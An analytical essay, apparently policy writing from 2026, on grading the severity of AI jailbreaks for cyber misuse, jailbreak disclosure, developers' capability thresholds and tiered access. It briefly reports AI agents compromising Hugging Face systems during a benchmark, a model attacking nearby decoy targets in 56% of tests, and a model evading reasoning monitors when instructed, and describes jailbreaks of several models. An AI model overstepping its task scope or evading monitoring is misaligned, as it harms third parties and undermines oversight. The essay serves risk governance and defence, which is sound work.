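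The best argument for putting safeguards on a model like Fable 5, even though open-weight models will catch up, is that the safeguards delay attackers. A jailbreak that works on hard flaws ends that delay, moving the attacker from the last column to the middle one. A jailbreak that works only on easy flaws leaves the delay mostly intact.

The time helps only if defenders use it. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that an unprotected Mythos would have been much more dangerous in February 2026 than after months of patching through Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. That must be true of flaws maintainers have fixed. But in September most of the flaws in Glasswing's public ledger were still unfixed, and patches don't protect machines whose owners never install them.

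*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI may favour attackers even more than this, because the strongest models are expensive to run and a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker can pick a small part. If checking one component costs $200, a company with 1,000 components has to spend $200,000, while an attacker can check ten of them for $2,000 (invented numbers). The paper also predicts that AI will automate whole attacks, at a speed and scale people could not match.

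The cost argument is weaker for shared software. One thorough search of a widely used open-source library can protect every company that installs the fix, so defenders can share the cost, as they effectively did when Anthropic paid for Glasswing's searches. The argument is much stronger for a company's own code and network setup, which nobody else will check.

The events of autumn 2026 fit either view. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people called "Black October". He takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. But a count of disclosures doesn't show how many organisations patched in time.

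Sperisen and colleagues point out that CTFs leave out the help AI gives defenders, and recommend tests in which defenders try to detect and stop the attack. To compare how much AI helps each side, testers would also have to give those defenders AI and measure how long they take to install a fix. A model could raise an attacker's success rate against an undefended network by 25 percentage points and still leave a well-run company safer than before, while being a serious danger to a hospital whose equipment nobody can update.

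## Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Knowing only that a model can be jailbroken doesn't help much, because UK AISI has eventually jailbroken every system it has tested. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. Developers and officials therefore need a way to tell dangerous jailbreaks from trivial ones.

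Anthropic is developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to grade jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It outlined the scale on June 30 and had published a fuller draft by July 3, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

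### Four axes and a sum

A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes. Capability gain, also called uplift, runs from 0 to 4. The table combines the descriptions in Anthropic's two drafts.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or saves experts a lot of time, and misuse would have severe consequences |
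| Breadth | On how many tasks and targets does the technique work? | A single vulnerability (scores 0) | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | A lot of skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, working on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (scores 0) | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

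Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability. Ease of weaponization depends mainly on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use the jailbreak. A technique that takes forty carefully worded messages but produces a working browser exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. False alarms reduce capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real flaws.

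The sum of the four scores determines the initial level. If capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor may use judgement to raise the initial level but not to lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are a single output that is severe in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

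The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from arguing away an embarrassing total, but whoever assigns the four scores can still keep the total low.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, to illustrate the role of capability gain. A huge number of Java programs use Log4j, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) gives the flaw's score as 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws.

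A jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, so the same finding can be graded differently at different times. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak would have been severe, giving the attacker a way into servers that nobody knew to protect. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

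The flaw's CVSS score did not fall in the same way, because CVSS rates the danger of the flaw itself, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to that danger. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base part of a CVSS score describes qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time. A server that still runs the old version of Log4j, for example, is as easy to break into as it was in 2021.

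0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier score from a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, has no baseline. It rates techniques from 0 to 10 by factors such as how many companies' models they work on and how closely the answers match the forbidden content. A technique that got ten models to find Log4Shell today could score well on those factors while giving attackers nothing new.

A CJS level needs a date for the same reason. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. A jailbreak that unlocked only this level of skill in Fable 5 would have had a high capability gain in June and a much lower one by October.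 Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits when rivals' models count towards the baseline, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

A technique that gets a model to find an old flaw such as Log4Shell might also get it to find a new one. Today's CJS-0 rating applies only to the old flaw, so an assessor who gives the technique itself a CJS-0 is assuming that it would not work on anything harder.

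### Scoring the Amazon finding

The severity of the Amazon finding depends heavily on capability gain. The table's middle column follows Anthropic's account, in which weaker models reproduced everything that Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. The right-hand column assumes instead that Fable 5 had found flaws that other models miss. Its scores are illustrative, with every axis running from 0 to 4.

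| Axis | Anthropic's account | If other models had missed the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1, for several flaws but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 3, for a simple change of wording followed by some manual work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 3, because the researchers needed only days |
| Result | CJS-0 | 10 out of 16 |

The technique has the same scores for breadth, ease and discoverability in both columns. Those three scores would total 7 points, but according to Anthropic, nobody adds them up. The severity level for a total of 10 depends on the cut-offs, but it is very unlikely to be "informational".

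Suppose the weaker models could produce the exploit demonstration only once in fifty attempts, while Fable 5 produced it nearly every time. Capability gain might then be 1 instead of 0, which would raise the total from 0 to 8. Anthropic published no success rates for its replication, so outsiders can't rule this out. Moving capability gain from 0 to 1 affects the total more than any other one-point change on the scale, and it is where a developer has the strongest motive to choose the lower score.

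The rule that a zero ends the scoring also works badly when the test is easy. If testers try a technique only on flaws that every model can find, even a universal jailbreak will score zero. A better rule would leave the level undecided until testers had tried the technique on tasks that weaker models fail.

Other testers avoid part of this problem by grading the request and the answer separately. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend this in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, published by the data and testing company Scale AI. In Amazon's case, the request to fix code was innocent, so the severity of the jailbreak would depend on what Fable 5 returned. The paper also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which CJS does not measure. But neither grade shows whether the attacker could have got the answer elsewhere.

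### Who decides the score

Developers have an interest in low scores for their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but object to developers grading themselves. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems. They want each developer to publish its rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Researchers could then appeal to an independent assessor, and a developer that overruled the assessor would have to include the case in published statistics.

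A public rubric is an improvement because it makes disagreements explicit. An official who thought the Amazon finding was serious would have to explain why its capability gain was above zero, and Anthropic would have to defend its score of zero. But neither could settle the matter without evidence about the baseline, and Anthropic itself produced that evidence in June.

In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government do the comparison instead. The proposal came four days before Anthropic outlined its scale. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. Three of the proposed axes resemble Anthropic's: "universality" is close to breadth, "unlocks" to capability gain and "diffusion" to discoverability.

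The remaining CNAS axis, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, for a conversation or for a long task in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, though one would be useful. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions within hours, and within days the institute had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks. An assessor could record that progress under "depth", but under CJS would have to reflect it in the scores for breadth or ease.

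Government assessors have interests too. The NSA, for example, already wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post. An agency in that position might overrate a jailbreak's severity, just as a developer might underrate it. An assessor independent of the government and the developer would be more credible to both.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The criteria closely follow Anthropic's draft, but because this proposal comes from an industry body instead of a single company, it is less likely that every company will use its own scale. The conflict of interest remains, because the Forum's scale would rate jailbreaks of its own members' models.

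Resilient Cyber favors moving the work to an existing standards group, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and the groups represented include NIST, the NSA, Google and Anthropic. The essay discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Still, a group that includes both government and industry would answer the objections to either acting alone.

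### Adding up unlike things

Adding the scores treats one point of discoverability as equal to one point of capability gain, and nobody has shown that they are equal. The scores are ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A: slightly helps novices, and everyone knows it | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
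| Jailbreak B: gives expert-level help, and few people know it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A gets the higher total, although many security experts would worry more about B.

Adding can be defended if each score works like a logarithm. The harm from a jailbreak plausibly depends on several factors multiplied together, because doubling the number of people who have the technique would roughly double the number of attacks. If G, B, E and D are the underlying sizes of the four factors, then

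harm ≈ G × B × E × D

log(harm) ≈ log G + log B + log E + log D

so adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the factors. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". It also explains why zero capability gain needs a special rule. If a jailbreak adds nothing, the product is zero whatever the other factors are, but an ordinary sum would still count the other three scores.

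The defence works only if a point multiplies the harm by the same amount on every axis. If each point triples the harm, A is 3⁵, or 243, times as bad as B. But if a point of capability gain multiplies the harm by 10 and a point on any other axis only doubles it, A comes to 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 and B to 10⁴ × 2⁴ = 160,000, which makes B about four times as bad as A. Under the rules, graders could use their judgement to raise B's level but not to lower A's.

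The method used to develop CVSS 4.0 could improve on guesswork. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* explains that the system's designers sorted the possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, and experts compared examples from the groups to work out their order. Four axes with five scores each give only 500 combinations with a capability gain above zero. A panel of security experts could compare a sample of these and check whether the totals put them in a sensible order. The experts might share the same mistakes, but the weights would have some basis beyond the convenience of adding scores.

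### A severe output from a narrow jailbreak

Some jailbreaks would get a low total score even though their output is an emergency. Suppose a technique works once, after many attempts, on one program, and the person who discovered it tells nobody else. It might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else. If the output was a previously unknown flaw as serious as Log4Shell, 4 out of 16 would badly understate the danger.

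Anthropic addresses this by allowing the developer to use judgement to raise the level. The rule specifically covers jailbreaks that lead to the discovery of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. This is sensible, but it makes the grading of the most important cases depend more on the developer's discretion than on the rubric. A fixed minimum would be harder to evade. The rules could, for example, require at least CJS-3 for any jailbreak that leads to the discovery of an unknown critical flaw in software with millions of users.

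Rating the software flaw separately from the jailbreak would also help. The flaw could get its own CVSS score, and the software's maintainers would need to patch it even if the AI developer fixed the jailbreak right away, because that fix only keeps people from using the jailbreak to find other flaws.

### What went wrong with CVSS

Much of the criticism of CVSS is about how organisations used it. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by the base score, which does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the context. Security teams also use a separate system that estimates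 how likely attackers are to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.

CJS avoids part of this trouble because capability gain and discoverability both change with circumstances. But none of the four axes measures whether criminals are already using a jailbreak. AI developers can find this out more easily than software companies can, because the model runs on their own servers or their partners'. Anthropic could search the 30 days of traffic it keeps for a reported technique. The search would miss attackers who had reworded the technique beyond recognition, but a confirmed case of misuse would be a strong reason to act quickly.

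Resilient Cyber also wants the score to reflect what a model is connected to, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's systems. That is true for the company running the agent, but it matters less for the misuse that CJS covers, in which attackers use a general-purpose model against someone else and can connect it to whatever tools they like. A company deploying an agent would need its own assessment in addition to the CJS level, and the history of CVSS suggests that many companies would skip it.

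### How findings reach developers

A developer can grade and fix a jailbreak only if someone reports it. Along with the draft scale, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider its terms unusually open. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The programme does not pay researchers for their reports.

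Most other routes for reporting jailbreaks are worse. Anthropic and OpenAI run paid programmes for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted, sign an NDA and have their findings graded against an unpublished rubric. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws.

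SpaceXAI directs people to an email address to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out. Google has argued that reporting programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples. Anthropic's retrained classifier gives their argument some support, since it was ready within weeks of the Amazon report, though it also blocked more coding work.

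Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would give it to criminals. Publication would raise its discoverability score on the CJS scale to the maximum, from as low as zero. But an indefinite ban on publication hides how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. Software companies and researchers have traditionally compromised on an embargo of a few months, after which the researcher may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for jailbreaks, with harmful outputs and full prompts kept private and exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

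Anthropic's cyber programme does not pay people for finding jailbreaks, which is a weakness. The company has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. Legal risk also deters researchers, because probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) provides legal wording that developers could use to protect researchers who act in good faith. It also provides a standard report form and proposes a centre to pass reports to every company affected.

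Developers in the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* confirms that they have shared collections of jailbreaks. This helps when one technique works on several companies' models, but it doesn't help outside researchers who can't get their findings to any member.

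Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal is an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one rubric, alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the researcher publish after an embargo. It would also pay bounties from a fund the developers finance. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports of AI flaws through that centre's process.

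A clearinghouse would store working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would also need developers' cooperation to test fixes and their money to pay bounties, so it might not be fully independent of them. Even so, it would improve on what happened in June, when the finding reached the government through a phone call from the chief executive of one of Anthropic's largest investors. With a clearinghouse, Anthropic and the officials would have started from the same written report and an outside estimate of the finding's severity, including whether other models could do the same.

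## How developers turn test results into release decisions

A severity level describes one jailbreak, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider all the ways people might misuse it, most of which nobody has tried yet. The largest AI companies have published frameworks for making this decision. The companies name a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and test whether a new model has reached it. If it has, they add safeguards, and people inside the company then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results alone do not determine that judgement.

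### Setting the threshold

Developers decide what to test by working backwards from a harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies choosing a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and listing the steps an attacker would have to complete. The companies then look for the step that stops most attackers. If few criminals can build a working exploit for well-protected software, for instance, the developer should test whether the model can build one.

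Most companies base their thresholds on a model's abilities, as a compromise. They could instead set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but a model trained with more computing power is not always more dangerous. They could also set a limit on the probability of serious harm, but nobody can estimate that reliably. The table gives shortened versions of some of the cyber thresholds that the Forum collected from its members in January 2026. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owner has made it difficult to attack.

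| Developer and threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
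| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best practice, from start to finish, without human help |

OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical in September 2026.

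The differences between these definitions matter to the Fable 5 dispute. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional harm, and Amazon's covers only help beyond what public tools and research offer. An unchanged model can fall below a relative threshold like these because rival models have caught up. OpenAI's Critical threshold is absolute because it depends only on what the model itself can do. If an open-weight model learned to build the same browser exploits as a closed one, a developer with a relative threshold could argue that the closed model no longer needs special safeguards, but a developer with an absolute threshold could not.

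A relative threshold is the better measure of the harm from a single release. But if every developer uses one, each can justify its release by pointing to the others' models, and the overall danger can keep rising in steps that are each too small to count as significant.

The Forum recommends combining several tests, because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has reached a threshold. Useful signs include finding zero-day flaws, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a network and attacking a hardened target without human help, each significantly better than existing tools allow. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has worked out which combination of results is enough.

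### Inability and safeguards

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model cannot do serious harm, or that it can but outsiders cannot get it to. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), written for UK AISI, applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is acceptable. Arguing inability was still realistic in November 2024 because no model had completed any of UK AISI's expert-level CTFs.

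A developer arguing from inability might claim that a model could not help a novice break into a hospital's network. The developer would choose tasks that the novice could not do alone and show that the model fails them, even with good tools, a large budget and the safeguards off. This argument does not hold if the testers did not get the model's best performance. An argument from safeguards can fail because real attackers may be more skilled or patient than the testers.

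| Evidence | Effect on an inability argument | Effect on a safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| CTFs, benchmarks and cyber ranges with safeguards off | Failure supports it and success on hard tasks undermines it | None, except to show how good the safeguards need to be |
| Previously unknown flaws found in real software | Undermines it if the flaws are serious | None |
| Trials comparing people with and without the model | Little uplift supports it, if the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard | None, unless the safeguards were on |
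| Jailbreak tests | A block has no effect | Failure by skilled testers supports it and success weakens it |

Anthropic never argued that Fable 5 was unable to find flaws, so Amazon's test could count only against the safeguards.

Both arguments aim to keep the same product small. If N is the number of attempts at misuse, q the chance of getting past the safeguards and s the chance that the unblocked model completes the task, then

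expected successes = N × q × s

Safeguards that were good enough for one model can be far too weak for its successor, even if nobody discovers a new jailbreak. In a hypothetical case with 10,000 attempts, each attempt has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, and those that do have a 1% chance of completing the task, so about 20 succeed. If a new model raises that 1% to 30%, about 600 succeed under the same safeguards. To get back to 20, the developer would have to cut the chance of a bypass from 20% to about 0.7%.

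### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

By April 2026 Anthropic could no longer make an inability argument for its best model, Mythos Preview. It warned that the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws made a wide release too dangerous, and controlled the risk by limiting access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). (Anthropic's own progress report in May gave the number as about 50.) The evidence was mostly about capability, especially the previously unknown flaws the model had found in real software and the working exploits it had written.

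Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 was at least as capable as the earlier model, so the case for releasing it rested on the classifiers. Anthropic's main evidence was that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI had got answers to single harmful questions, but Anthropic was more worried about long attacks, so it released the model on a judgement that the risk was acceptable. The jailbreak tests did not measure how much one good answer helps an attacker.

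### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI's models improved on a capture-the-flag exercise from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company said it would from then on plan as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity.

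OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before the company releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, these safeguards have to be in place during development, even if the company never plans a release.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had not shown that Astra had these abilities, but acting without that proof was sensible because capability tests tend to understate what a model can do.

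By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. While working on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, which has 20 serious V8 flaws, Astra found two other flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

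This evidence fits the definition only loosely. The definition refers to "many" critical systems and to work without human intervention, whereas OpenAI described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also summarised the finding as an ability to work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker requirement. The company may have had other results that it did not publish. Rating a model too high is also safer than rating it too low, and UK AISI's "Zero Energy" tests later gave good support to the other half of the definition, which concerns attacking hardened targets from a general goal.

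OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, despite the model's Critical rating. Its most advanced cyber abilities were at first reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI had judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

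The 91.5% probably exaggerates Astra's improvement over earlier GPT models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them. The figure probably also understates the public version's protection, because the tests left out its classifiers. If a classifier stopped 99% of what the model let through (an invented figure), only about one request in 1,200 would succeed. But this assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently, and a prompt that gets past the model may also be more likely than average to get past the classifier.

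OpenAI also had to consider whether a model might attack someone without any user asking it to. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running the ExploitGym benchmark. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It later ran the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when testers told it to, which makes that monitoring a weaker backup than it was for earlier models.

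### GPT-6 Cyber and tiered access

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to far fewer people. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that approved customers got it first because of the risk that it would help attackers. OpenAI's evidence of the model's capabilities included the 948 Linux exploits, 588 of which used previously unknown flaws.

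GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating but very different access. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to perform better and to refuse less, so GPT-6 Cyber partly lacks the safeguards that justified a general release of Astra. OpenAI relies instead on knowing who the users are. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which addresses accidents like the one at Hugging Face but not deliberate misuse by a dishonest customer.

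This arrangement is called tiered access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives users approved for defensive work, such as reviewing code, the general model without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives people who develop exploits or attack systems with permission the specially trained Cyber models. Applicants prove their identity and make legal statements about how they will use the model, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal.

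OpenAI measured the effect of the two levels by counting how often a model answered requests for advanced offensive work, such as building exploit chains.

| Access, August 2026 | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

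The 95.0% score is a good result for a vetted researcher, but the same score on the public model would mean that the safeguards had failed almost completely. To interpret a score on this test, readers therefore need to know which version was tested and who can use it.

Removing the outer filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals on these requests came from the model's own training. Someone who got past only the filters would have gained very little. The test did not cover requests that the model is willing to answer, where the filters may matter more.

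The test measures only willingness, and the two GPT-5.6 models were much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, but the general model did best on the standard version of ExploitBench and also wrote better vulnerability reports. The general model, which everyone could use, therefore already had most of the ability that OpenAI reserves for Red customers, but it was trained to refuse such requests. A reliable jailbreak of that model could give an attacker much of the ability that the vetting is meant to withhold.

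Anthropic has a similar programme with three levels, and Shao reports that Google has one called Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

Vetting works only if the developer can also see how customers use the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models for business customers whose requests it has agreed not to keep, and for those who reach its models through another company's platform. A hospital or bank may have good reasons for wanting no record, but OpenAI would then have little chance of noticing a stolen account.

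The companies differ mainly in how many people they approve. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations while OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber to anyone who could pass its highest level of verification. Suppose that each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year (another invented figure) of leaking to someone who would misuse it, independently of the others. With 40 accounts, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4%. With 5,000 it is over 99%. A company that approves thousands of people should therefore expect a leak and needs monitoring that can catch it quickly. Approving only 40 lets a company be more confident about its users, but leaves nearly all defenders without the model.

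### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. After Fable 5, the pause partly returned Anthropic to its position in April, when it had a model it was willing to give to selected users but not to everyone.

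The pause follows from the need for safeguards to keep up with a model's abilities. If each new model is much better at completing attacks, filters that were adequate for Fable 5 may leave too much risk with its successor. To end the pause, Anthropic therefore needs evidence that skilled people, given enough time, fail to get dangerous help from the new model with the improved filters on. Another high score on a cyber range would show only that the model is dangerous, which Anthropic already assumes.

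### Thresholds without numbers

None of the thresholds above includes a number. Companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this leaves developers to decide how much help is acceptable. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" is no clearer, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from identical results without either breaking its own rules.

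The usual defence for not setting numerical limits is that they go out of date, and the record supports it. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTF exercise in August 2025. A limit of 75% would have seemed distant then, but a model passed that score three months later. Success on puzzles is also an imperfect measure of potential harm. Meta's threshold is more concrete, giving a fully patched network with multi-factor login as an example, but whether a model has met it is still open to argument. UK AISI's hardest range resembled such a network, but it was not fully patched and had no defenders.

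This is a good argument against permanent numbers, but a developer could still publish, before testing each model, the scores that would trigger stricter treatment. It could let its staff override them only in the direction of more caution. It could also set a standard for safeguards in advance. Anthropic's aim that Fable 5 should withstand several days of attack by top experts is close to such a standard, and would be better if Anthropic specified how many experts, what access they have and what counts as a break.

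### Developers as their own judges

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Its members work for a company that earns money from releases and so has a reason to play down risk. But OpenAI also has a reason to advertise how powerful its models are, because security is a growing business for it. Shao cites a forecast that companies worldwide would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, almost twice the previous year's total, and notes that OpenAI's new chief revenue officer came from that industry. A high risk rating therefore doesn't prove that the company is being honest.

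In OpenAI's favour, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, somewhat to its own disadvantage, and outsiders have confirmed the jump in ability. Irregular, which tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests provide a check on the capability rating, but a much weaker one on whether the safeguards are good enough, where a company under commercial pressure has the most room to judge itself leniently.

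A developer can also revise the framework it uses for release decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, just as a model reached the top level for the first time. OpenAI had good reasons to do so, since it first published the framework in 2023, long before any model could attack a real company by accident. But a company that revises its standard when the standard starts to constrain it should expect suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing how the old and new versions would each have treated the model.

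### The cost to defenders

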